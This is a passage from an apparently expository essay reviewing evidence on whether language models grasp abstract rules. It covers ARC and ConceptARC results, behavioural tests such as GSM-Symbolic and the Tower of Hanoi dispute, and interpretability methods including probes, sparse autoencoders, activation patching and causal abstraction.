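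A decoder could easily tell the words apart from the early layers onwards, whether or not the model made the inference. How well the model represented the current rule depended more on whether it made the inference. A perfect parallelogram would give a cosine of 1, but in the higher layers the average was only 0.53 in sessions where the model made the inference and 0.45 in the others. A decoder trained to recognise the current rule from two of the words identified it correctly from the other two 92% of the time in the successful sessions and 81% in the others.

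To find out whether this arrangement helps, Zeng and Wang trained models to make the directions more parallel without training them to predict the responses. The share of sessions that showed the inference rose from 16% to 43%. Accuracy on the first word that tested the inference rose by about 21 percentage points when they trained the higher layers this way, but by only 5 points for the lower ones. This is better evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the geometry. The training uses the rule in force on each trial to compute the directions, so it also teaches the model to tell the two rules apart.

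The result also qualifies Csordás and colleagues' finding that the second half of Llama's layers mostly refines its prediction. A rule that a decoder can read in the higher layers may have been computed in lower layers and kept in the residual stream. But the training had its largest effect in the higher layers, which suggests that they do more with the rule than pass it on.

A similar division between layers appears when models solve problems in formal logic. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave four models problems such as "A is true, B is false, C = (not A or not B). C is" (the answer is "true"). They replaced the activations for one part of the problem at a time with an average, to find the layers where that part mattered. The facts about A and B mattered most in early layers, the formula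 in middle layers and the question in late ones. This order stayed the same when the formula came before the facts, so it doesn't just reflect the order of the text.

Chen, Yan and colleagues analysed only problems that a model answered correctly both before and after they changed one fact to reverse the answer. Qwen3 8B passed this check on 75% of problems with the facts first, but Llama 3.1 8B passed on 38%, and random guessing would pass on 25%. The stages in Qwen3 are therefore good evidence about how a model reasons when it can do the task, but many of Llama's successes may have been luck.

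### From 0% to 95% on ARC

The best-known test of abstract relations is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the software engineer François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which the second grid is a changed version of the first. The solver has to find the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. In one puzzle from ConceptARC, a simpler set in the same format, the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects, whatever their size, shape or colour.

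For years the ARC puzzles were the sceptics' best example. Chollet reported in 2024 that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. The winning score in the 2024 competition was about 54%, below the 85% required for the grand prize. Soon afterwards, an early version of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, scored 76% with little computation and 88% with a lot. People average 64% on a somewhat easier set of the puzzles.

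Chollet and his colleagues then released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0% on it. Puzzles of this kind no longer support the claim that networks cannot infer an abstract rule from a few examples.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and it determines how much of the game so far the model can still consult. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, while the Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for managing this information.

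The two scores describe different systems, one of which gets more help from the surrounding software. If that help mainly lets the model keep track of earlier moves, the lower score partly reflects poor memory and understates the model's grasp of the rules. Similarly, when GPT-4 was tested on shuffled alphabets, a tool for counting letters revealed an ability that the model couldn't show without it. But the higher score isn't simply a measure of what the network itself understands, because it also reflects the software's help.

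Even a perfect score on ARC would be little evidence that a network can draw analogies between subjects as different as compost heaps and atom bombs. The examples in a puzzle and the grid to be changed are all made of the same coloured cells, so the solver rarely has to connect two very different subjects. *ARCANA* (2026) introduces a benchmark that uses grids to test such distant analogies. It identifies only two public puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 that explicitly invite one, both of which make sense as pictures of water.

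### Right answers from the wrong rules

A model could also solve an ARC puzzle without using the abstraction the puzzle's designer had in mind. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* by asking models to state their rules. They used the 480 puzzles of ConceptARC, which are built around concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". They classified each rule as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or inconsistent with the examples.

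For the puzzle about removing the top and bottom objects, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the intended rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the number that stands for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fits the examples but fails on the test grid. The numbers only encode the colours as text, and nobody meant their order to matter. In another puzzle, the intended answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude proposed finding the rarest values and taking the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer.

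With text input and access to code, o3 solved 76% of the puzzles, while people solved 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, as did about 27% of Gemini's, 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's. The models tended to describe their rules in terms of cells, rows and numbers, while people more often referred to objects and shapes.

The gap between models and people may be smaller than these figures suggest. Beger and colleagues couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct answers. If all of these were unintended, the human figure would be about 26%, though most were probably just badly expressed. People also saw coloured pictures, so the numbers that misled Gemini couldn't mislead them. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested people on the text version. Their main point still holds, because companies report ARC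 scores from the text version as evidence of humanlike abstraction.

A stated rule is also only indirect evidence of how a model found its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of its addition described carrying the 1, which it had not done. Beger and colleagues found that the models' grids matched their stated rules in more than 90% of the cases examined. The rules therefore usually describe the answers correctly, but another method could have produced the same grids. The most convincing cases are those like Gemini's, where an odd rule leads to a wrong answer that the intended rule would never give.

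When the models received pictures instead of text, their scores understated their grasp of the rules rather than overstating it. o3 solved only 29% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40%, and Gemini solved 6% but stated the rule for 24%. The models often found the rule but couldn't read or draw the grid accurately enough to apply it. So a test score can make a model's grasp of relations look better or worse than it is.

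Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested newer models on 1,600 new puzzles. They gave each puzzle ten test grids, so that a wrong rule that happened to work on one grid would usually fail on another. The best model they tried, Qwen3.5 27B, solved 63% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

The 23% score is strict, because one wrong grid fails the whole puzzle. Even a solver who gets each grid right 97% of the time would complete all ten in only 74% of puzzles. If Qwen3.5 had the same 63% chance on every grid, it would complete all ten in about 1% of puzzles, not 23%, so it must have a dependable method for some puzzles and an unreliable one for others. It did best on puzzles about the centre of something, at 83%, and much worse on "same and different", at 36%, and counting, at 33%. The models tested are middle-sized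 ones that anyone can download, well behind GPT-6 Astra, so the figures don't show what the strongest systems can do.

Mondorf and colleagues also looked at how Qwen3.5 represents the puzzles once it has read the examples. They took three puzzles i, j and k, where i and j involve the same action, such as recolouring or moving an object, and k involves a different one. They then measured how often the activations h for i and j were closer together than those for i and k:

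P[ d(h_i, h_j) < d(h_i, h_k) ]

Here d is the distance between two sets of activations. A result of 50% would mean the network doesn't group puzzles by action at all. In the earliest layers, Qwen3.5 mainly grouped puzzles by how their grids were laid out. Grouping by action rose from 62% in those layers to 73% in a later one, and it hardly fell when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike. Grouping by the broader concepts that ConceptARC tests, such as "inside and outside", was weaker, reaching 65% in the same later layer.

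Qwen3.5's activations therefore represent something shared by puzzles with different pictures and rules, and this becomes clearer in later layers. But they seem to represent the fact that two puzzles both involve moving something more clearly than the fact that both depend on what is inside what. Mondorf and colleagues haven't yet changed these activations to see whether the model would then apply a different action, so Qwen3.5 may group the puzzles this way without using the groups to solve them.

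## What can behavioural tests show?

As the ConceptARC puzzles showed, a model can give the right answer for the wrong reason, or a wrong answer even though it has found the rule. A behavioural test compares a system's answers with the right ones without looking inside it, so the test can provide evidence about understanding only if systems that work in different ways would answer differently. For any test, it is therefore useful to ask how a lookup table, a set of heuristics and a system with the general rule would each answer.

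### Why a high score is weak evidence

A lookup table can get full marks if the test questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data. Researchers call this overlap contamination. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, found a hint of it in results on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Language models did worse on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones, although people had done better on them. The 2024 questions may have been in the training data, but it is also possible that the 2025 questions were easier for people and harder for models.

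New questions prevent contamination, but they don't rule out shortcuts. If they come from the same source as the old ones, the same cues will usually still predict the answers. As Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another sample from the same source. That score doesn't show whether the model can use the same knowledge in other ways.

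People draw conclusions from exam scores that go beyond the exam itself because they know what usually accompanies a good score. A law student who does well on the bar exam has probably also read cases and can probably apply the law to a new one. GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on that exam, but Chen and colleagues note that its score reflects no legal experience and may not reflect the ability to generalise that the exam tests in people. They also mention Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it, which is relevant because developers do aim for high scores on well-known tests.

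### When a failure hides an ability

Linguists distinguish competence, what someone knows, from performance, what they manage to do on a given occasion. A tired speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. Language models can also fail a test for reasons that have little to do with what it is meant to measure. GPT-4 did poorly with shuffled alphabets partly because it had trouble counting letters, and o3 scored low on picture puzzles partly because it had trouble reading the grid.

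One could use this distinction to excuse any failure, so anyone who blames a test's format should be able to say which change of format would remove the failure, and then try it. If the model still fails after the change, the explanation is much less plausible. The counting explanation did fairly well by this standard, because access to code removed much of GPT-4's difficulty.

### One word problem, changed four ways

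Freeborn offers a condition that any system has to meet if it has done more than memorise. Let ω be a situation, p the property that a system S has to predict, and p̂(S, ω) its prediction. Let π be any change to the situation that leaves alone whatever determines p. Then

p̂(S, ω) ≈ p̂(S, π(ω))

should hold for every such change and every situation in the range we care about. Take this problem: "Ana has 12 apples. She gives 5 to Ben and buys 3 more. How many apples does she have?" The answer is 12 − 5 + 3 = 10, and it should still be 10 if Ana becomes Mia or the apples become pears.

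A system that says "10" to everything meets this condition perfectly. Freeborn presents it as necessary rather than sufficient, and his account separately requires the system to track p. We can turn that requirement into a second test. If a change ρ does alter what determines p, the prediction should move to the new right answer:

p̂(S, ρ(ω)) ≈ p(ρ(ω))

This fits a view that Chen and colleagues attribute to the philosopher James Woodward, that understanding how things are connected means being able to say what would happen if they were different. For example, if Ben gives 5 apples to Ana instead, she ends up with 20.

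Suppose a lookup table stores the original question word for word, and a system of heuristics starts with the first number, subtracts any number that comes after "gives" and adds any number that comes after "buys". The two would answer as follows.

| Version of the problem | Lookup table | Heuristics | General rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mia and pears instead of Ana and apples | no entry | 10 | 10 |
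| 47 apples at the start instead of 12 | no entry | 45 | 45 |
| Added: "The shop gives her 2 stickers" | no entry | 8 | 10 |
| Ben gives 5 to Ana | no entry | 10 | 20 |

Changing the names and numbers in a test problem exposes a system that looks up memorised answers, but not one that relies on heuristics. To expose heuristics, the tester has to guess what they might be and write a version of the problem on which they fail, which is much harder when nobody knows how the system works.

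The tester also has to decide which changes are irrelevant, and Freeborn accepts that this depends on what we want to know. Swapping who gave 5 apples to whom should change the answer if the problem asks how many apples Ana has, but not if it asks how many she and Ben have between them.

### New rules and irrelevant clauses

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested language models on familiar tasks with changed rules. For example, the models had to add in base 9 instead of base 10, and work with a version of the programming language Python that counts positions from one instead of zero. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 often had some success with the new rules, but they did consistently worse than with the usual ones.

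In base 9, a column carries when it reaches nine, so 27 + 35 is 63. A table of ordinary sums, or heuristics tuned to them, would give 62. A system that understands why people carry at ten should be able to carry at nine. But if no column reaches nine, the answer is the same in base 10 as in base 9, as with 21 + 34 = 55, so a model could get some of the questions right while ignoring the new rule.

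A low score on such a test can also have more than one explanation. Many people who add well in base 10 would make mistakes in base 9, out of habit or lack of practice. Failing in base 9 is evidence that someone doesn't understand how number systems work in general, but it is weak evidence that they don't understand ordinary addition.

*GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 paper by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues, turned school word problems into templates and filled in different names and numbers, while keeping the rules for solving them the same. (Four of its authors also worked on *The Illusion of Thinking*.) The models' accuracy varied from one version to the next and fell when only the numbers changed. Adding one clause that sounded relevant but wasn't reduced accuracy by up to 65%.

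A lookup table would fail on almost all of the altered problems, so the models weren't simply reciting answers. Adding irrelevant clauses was a far better test of whether the models were using heuristics or a rule, and their large drops in accuracy suggest that many of them were combining whatever numbers they found. Changing the numbers is less revealing because larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, so a model may set up the right calculation and still get the wrong answer.

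The irrelevant clauses also break a convention of school problems, which rarely include numbers that don't matter. A pupil who assumes that every number has a use is being reasonable, if not very careful. Without results from pupils on the same problems, it's hard to say how far the models fell short of people. The models in both studies are also two or three years old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models do.

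### Definitions without use

People misunderstand things in fairly predictable ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write haikus that are wrong in the same way. That is why a teacher can learn a lot from a few questions. Mancoridis and colleagues put this formally. Let an interpretation f of a concept assign 1 to every valid definition or example and 0 to every invalid one, and let f* be the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a keystone if, for every interpretation that a person might have,

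f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S implies f = f*

Nobody who misunderstands the concept can answer every keystone question correctly, but this holds only for the ways that people interpret it. If a model can misunderstand haikus in ways that no person does, it might answer all the questions correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that were only façades.

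"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" took a correct definition as a sign of apparent understanding, then tested whether models could use the concept. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were right. The models then had to recognise examples of the concepts they had defined correctly, produce examples, and edit texts so that they did or didn't fit the concept. They failed 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. The reported failure rate for recognition is 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1, so the models were wrong about 27.5% of the time. GPT-4o, for example, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then correctly said that they didn't rhyme.

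A lookup table would do well on the definitions, since textbooks repeat them in similar words, and badly on nearly everything else. A system that knows the general rule should do well on both. The results fall in between, which is consistent with heuristics, but also with a system that knows the rule and can't always apply it. Plenty of people can define a Shakespearean sonnet but couldn't write a decent one. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't test people on the same tasks, and relied instead on examples of mistakes that, in their judgement, nobody who understood the concept would make. Poetry is also an awkward test for a system that reads tokens rather than sounds, though that doesn't explain mistakes in game theory.

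The researchers checked whether one definition was too little evidence to credit a model with a concept. When they also required the model to classify several examples correctly, its success on further examples rose only modestly.

In a second experiment, models produced an example or a counterexample of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation which it was. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted in about 32% of cases, compared with 2% or less for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 still failed often when it had to use the concepts. Its mistakes therefore look more like consistent misconceptions, or trouble with the tasks, than the internal incoherence that Mancoridis and colleagues emphasise.

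A third procedure had models write new questions, answer them and grade the answers. Claude, for instance, correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked its answer wrong. By this measure, even o3-mini was inconsistent about a third of the time. Since two ways of checking a model against itself can give such different results, the exact rates probably depend as much on the procedure as on the model. All of these models came out by early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

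### The Tower of Hanoi

*The Illusion of Thinking*, which came from Apple, set off a louder dispute. In one of its four puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another with the help of a third. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least

2ⁿ − 1

moves, so five disks take 31, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. A tester can make the puzzle longer without changing its rule. A lookup table would stop at the largest solution it had stored, while a system with the rule could in principle go on indefinitely.

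Shojaee and colleagues tested several reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle nearly every time with five disks. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and with more disks their accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the models failed, the models also wrote less reasoning, though they were well below their length limit. Spelling out the algorithm in the prompt hardly helped. The researchers concluded that the models' problem-solving ability does not generalise beyond a certain level of complexity.

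Two other observations fit this conclusion. Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but made a mistake before the fiftieth move with twelve, which is odd if it was following the same procedure both times. It also failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had probably seen few solutions to them.

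### Unsolvable puzzles and long answers

Within days, Lawsen (2025), who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, published *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which objected to the scoring. In the river puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Shojaee and colleagues had counted such cases as failures. They have since dropped these cases, but reply that most models already failed with three pairs.

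Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only puzzles that have a solution. It reliably solved the river-crossing puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four people, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The larger puzzle is easier because a simple routine solves it. Two pairs row across and one pair rows back, and this repeats until everyone is over after 197 crossings. With a boat for three, the solver has to plan. The number of moves is therefore a bad measure of how much understanding a puzzle requires.

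Lawsen also objects that the answers are too long for the models to write out. He estimates that each move takes ten tokens, so a model limited to 64,000 tokens can't fit a full answer beyond about 12 or 13 disks. He admits that the failures start well before that, and suggests that models stop before reaching the limit. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But stopping early would only explain unfinished lists, and Shojaee and colleagues also found wrong moves. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came around the fortieth.

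Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. He ran too few trials for firm conclusions. A larger problem is that many textbooks contain such programs, so a lookup table could pass this test. The same kind of contamination can weaken a high score on a mathematics exam.

If long answers cause the failures, asking for a few moves at a time should help. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues did this, starting each request where the last one ended. In ten trials at each size, Gemini's success rate still dropped sharply at around eight disks. They conclude that the failures come partly from limits in the model's reasoning. The experiment rules out answer length as the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out occasional mistakes, since one wrong move still fails the trial. A model that makes the right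 move 99% of the time would complete the 255 moves needed for eight disks in about 8% of trials.

### Slips or a missing rule?

If slips are the cause, accuracy should fall in a regular way as the task gets longer. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, looked for such a pattern in eight repetitive tasks, using about 200,000 prompts. Their idea is that small errors in a model's attention add up until they push it to a wrong token. They derive the accuracy a for a task of length c:

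a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here r is a rate of noise, q is roughly the number of ways to go wrong, and γ and Γ are standard functions from calculus. If q is 2, the formula reduces to

a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

Suppose, for illustration, that r is 0.0001 and c is the number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Accuracy is then almost 100% with five disks, 92% with six, 46% with seven, 14% with eight and 4% with nine. A graph of these scores would look like a collapse, even though the system uses the same method throughout.

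The formula described most of the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 well, though it was off in some cases and failed completely in one. A simpler formula that gives every token the same independent risk of error fitted badly. The close agreement shows that a sudden drop in accuracy is not enough to infer that a model lacks the rule. It doesn't prove that noisy attention is the cause, because other processes could produce a similar curve. But if slips depended only on how many moves a model had already written, Claude shouldn't have failed so much sooner with twelve disks than with ten. Perhaps keeping track of more disks makes a slip more likely on each move, or perhaps Claude was using different methods.

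A better test would separate choosing a move from keeping track of the disks, as the design described in *LEAD* (2026) does. The prompt contains the best strategy, and the model has to write down every move and the resulting position. A model that chooses the right move but records the wrong position has made a bookkeeping error, whereas one that has the position right but chooses a move the strategy rules out has failed to apply the strategy.

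Newer models can solve harder puzzles, but they still fail once the difficulty is high enough. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that at the fourth level of difficulty in the Tower of Hanoi, every model tested failed completely except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. In a puzzle about measuring water by pouring it between jugs, all the models did perfectly up to the third level, only Gemini 3 Pro succeeded at the fourth, and none managed the fifth. Raju and Netrapalli's evidence suggests that a model could improve in this way by making fewer slips, without understanding the puzzle any better.

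### When every answer is the same

A researcher could test a system on every addition problem modulo 113, because there are only 12,769. A lookup table and a network that adds by rotating around a circle could both answer all of them correctly. Changing the numbers in a problem wouldn't distinguish them, because it would only produce another problem already in the test.

If understanding is just the ability to answer such questions, the table and the network understand modular addition equally well. People who hold a model-based account of understanding will disagree, but no further test question could settle the matter for them. Chen and colleagues note that, on this account, test scores can only be indirect evidence.

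Indirect evidence can still be strong. With a thousand possible names for each person, a hundred kinds of object and two-digit numbers, Ana's problem has trillions of versions. A system that correctly answers whichever version it is given almost certainly hasn't stored them all. But this argument depends on how much the system can store, which is a fact about its internals. The argument fails for Ned Block's table-driven machine only because a thought experiment sets no limit on storage.

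The argument from storage also gives little reason to rule out heuristics like those in Llama 3, which need far less storage than a table. Wrong answers can reveal heuristics, as the answer 8 does in Ana's problem, but a system with enough heuristics may make no mistakes in the range tested. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36 + 59 didn't reveal the model's unusual method, which researchers found only by tracing its features.

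## What can tests of the inner workings show?

Methods for looking inside a network can also mislead, and some support much stronger claims than others. Roughly from weakest to strongest, researchers can show what activates part of a network, use a probe to read information from that part, remove the part, replace its activations with those from another input, or match the network's whole computation to an algorithm.

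### Pictures

Pictures of the inputs that most activate a feature can show that it responds to something a person recognises. They rule out few other explanations, and people can easily misname the feature, as Zeiler and Fergus found with one that responded to grass.

Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer, can mislead more seriously. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image networks with random ones and redrew the maps. The maps from some popular methods hardly changed, so they couldn't have shown what the trained network had learned. Researchers have also mapped which words a language model's attention layers take information from. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the dispute that followed over whether such maps explain a model's output. A layer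 may copy information from a word without that information affecting the answer.

### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information, and activations usually preserve nearly everything about the input. If different inputs produce different activations, a powerful enough probe with enough training can learn to work out almost anything about the input, including things the network never worked out. A large probe trained on raw pixels, for example, would learn to classify the images itself.

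Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those. "Dog" might always count as a preposition, for example. Grammar is no help with such labels, so a probe can only memorise them word by word. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

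selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% of the real labels right and 92.8% of the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe got 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the linear one gives better evidence about ELMo because it is less able to learn the task by itself. On another task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, the nonlinear probe did slightly better with random rules (93.0%) than with real grammar (92.3%).

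The control can also change which layer seems to represent a property best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on parts of speech with ELMo's first layer than with its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but selectivity was higher in the second layer, 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read in the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises which words are usually nouns. Comparing accuracies is therefore not enough to establish what each layer represents.

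*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the control because "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, whereas its random label never changes, so the control rewards pure memorisation in a way that real grammar doesn't. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that got 74.48% of the random labels right, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe by this measure, but another test indicated the opposite. A probe can succeed on random labels partly because the network represents the identity of each word, so low selectivity is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that the grammar came entirely from the probe.

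It helps to design the control around the shortcut that a particular probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

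### Features in an untrained network

Researchers don't tell a sparse autoencoder which properties to look for, so it avoids one weakness of probes. But it may produce tens of thousands of features, too many to name by hand, so researchers often ask a language model to describe them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested how much these descriptions show. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They had Llama 3.1 70B describe a sample of the features from text that activated them, then use each description to judge whether the words marked in other passages also activated the feature.

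In the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained ones. Even a random network gives the word "cat" the same starting vector every time and transforms it with the same weights, so a feature that responds only to "cat" can appear without any learning. Such a feature is very easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, the scores fell to about chance.

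Other results are more favourable to sparse autoencoders. Trenton Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that such scores did distinguish trained from random single-layer transformers, and Heap and colleagues also saw a clearer gap in their smallest models. Adam Karvonen and colleagues found much more meaningful structure in trained chess networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that chess is very different from language, where a concept such as "serendipitous" is rare and so easier for a sparse method to isolate. They also stress that they are criticising the scores, not claiming that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

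One of their own measures did separate the networks. Let p_i be the share of a feature's activation that falls on token i. The spread is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

H is 0 for a feature that responds to one token and 3 for one that responds equally to eight. In the trained models, H tended to rise from layer to layer, whereas the random models' features still responded to only one or a few tokens in later layers. This is only weak evidence that training makes later layers more abstract, because a feature that responds equally to eight unrelated words also has an H of 3. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is better evidence, because nothing in a random network would lead one feature to respond to the bridge both in pictures and in several languages.

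### Removing a part or replacing its activations

If removing part of a network changes the answer, that part was not idle. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used this method to study written reasoning in five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They had each model answer questions directly and after writing out its reasoning, and identified the features that were active both times. They then subtracted those features from the run without reasoning and measured the change in the probability of the answer:

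Δp = P(answer before removal) − P(answer after removal)

Removing the shared features lowered this probability substantially. Removing the same number of other active features had almost no effect, even when the researchers matched the overall size of the change. This control matters because any large enough disturbance can make a model worse.

The researchers also tested whether the overlap between the two runs predicted the effect of removing the shared features. Cases with above-median overlap were only 8% more likely than usual to show an above-median effect. A list of active features is therefore a poor guide to which ones matter.

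Removal can also make a part seem more specific than it is. Taking out a radio's power supply silences it, although the power supply doesn't choose the station. Removal can instead make a part seem unused when another part does the same job. Because Claude 3.5 Haiku could also link Dallas to Austin directly, removing the Texas features might have left the answer unchanged even though the model was using them.

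Replacing activations avoids much of this difficulty. The researcher gives one part of the network the activations it would have for another input and predicts a specific new answer. For example, replacing the activations for Texas with those for California changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Damage can produce a wrong answer in many ways, but it would rarely produce that particular one. The replacement activations also come from a real input, though combining them with the rest of the network's activations may create a state that no real input would produce.

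### Matching a network to an algorithm

Several such replacements together can test a hypothesis about a whole computation. The theory behind this is causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents as protection against "just-so" stories about how a model works. On this account, a network implements an algorithm if changing its internal states has the same effects as changing the corresponding variables in the algorithm.

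Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher suspects it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. She thinks a certain group of activations in the middle layers holds S. She runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3, which gives 6, and on 4 + 7 + 9, which gives 20. She then runs it on 1 + 2 + 3 again, but replaces that group of activations with those from 4 + 7 + 9. If she is right, S changes from 3 to 11 and the network should output 11 + 3 = 14, which is not the answer to either sum. Other hypotheses about what the activations hold predict other answers.

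| What the replaced activations hold | Predicted output |
|---|---|
| a + b | 14 |
| a | 9 |
| b | 11 |
| b + c | 17 |
| The final total | 20 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 |

Even an output of 14 doesn't prove that the network has already added a and b, because replacing activations that hold 4 and 7 separately would also give 4 + 7 + 3 = 14. To check for this, the researcher could look for a smaller part of the group whose replacement gives 9 or 11. If she finds one, the network still holds the numbers separately at that point and probably adds them later.

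Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the general requirement as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is a change to the network. The function ω translates i into a change to the algorithm, and τ translates the network's resulting state into the algorithm's variables. The researcher should get the same result whether she changes the network and translates the outcome or translates the change and makes it to the algorithm. In the example, i inserts the activations from the second sum and ω(i) sets S to 11, so both sides of the equation give 14.

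The match is rarely perfect, so researchers report the share of swaps that give the predicted output, called interchange intervention accuracy. A variable like S may also be spread over many units. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies addition in Llama, describes a common solution called distributed alignment search. It keeps the network's weights fixed and trains a map to pick out a small set of directions in the activations, so that swapping the values along them produces the outputs the algorithm predicts. This method can find a variable that no single unit holds, but the map has been trained to pass the test.

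### When any algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be as complicated as one likes, almost any network matches almost any algorithm for its task. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can;
- every layer gives different inputs different activations;
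- in every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output;
- the steps of the algorithm can be fitted to the order of the layers;
- the network already solves the task.

These conditions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost always holds for transformers before training if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every output in practice.

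The three-number example shows roughly why the theorem is true. Every input produces different activations, so a complicated enough map can identify the two sums from them. After the swap, the map can translate the mixture back into whatever activations make the network output 14. The output then matches the hypothesis, but the map has done the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

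Sutter and colleagues also went beyond the theorem by testing language models that couldn't do the task. In one example, the model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and it has to supply "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Using nonlinear maps, they matched this algorithm to untrained Pythia models of every size they tried, with an accuracy of up to 100%. In the model with 410 million parameters, their most complex map matched the algorithm to the model almost perfectly throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only at around step 3,000.

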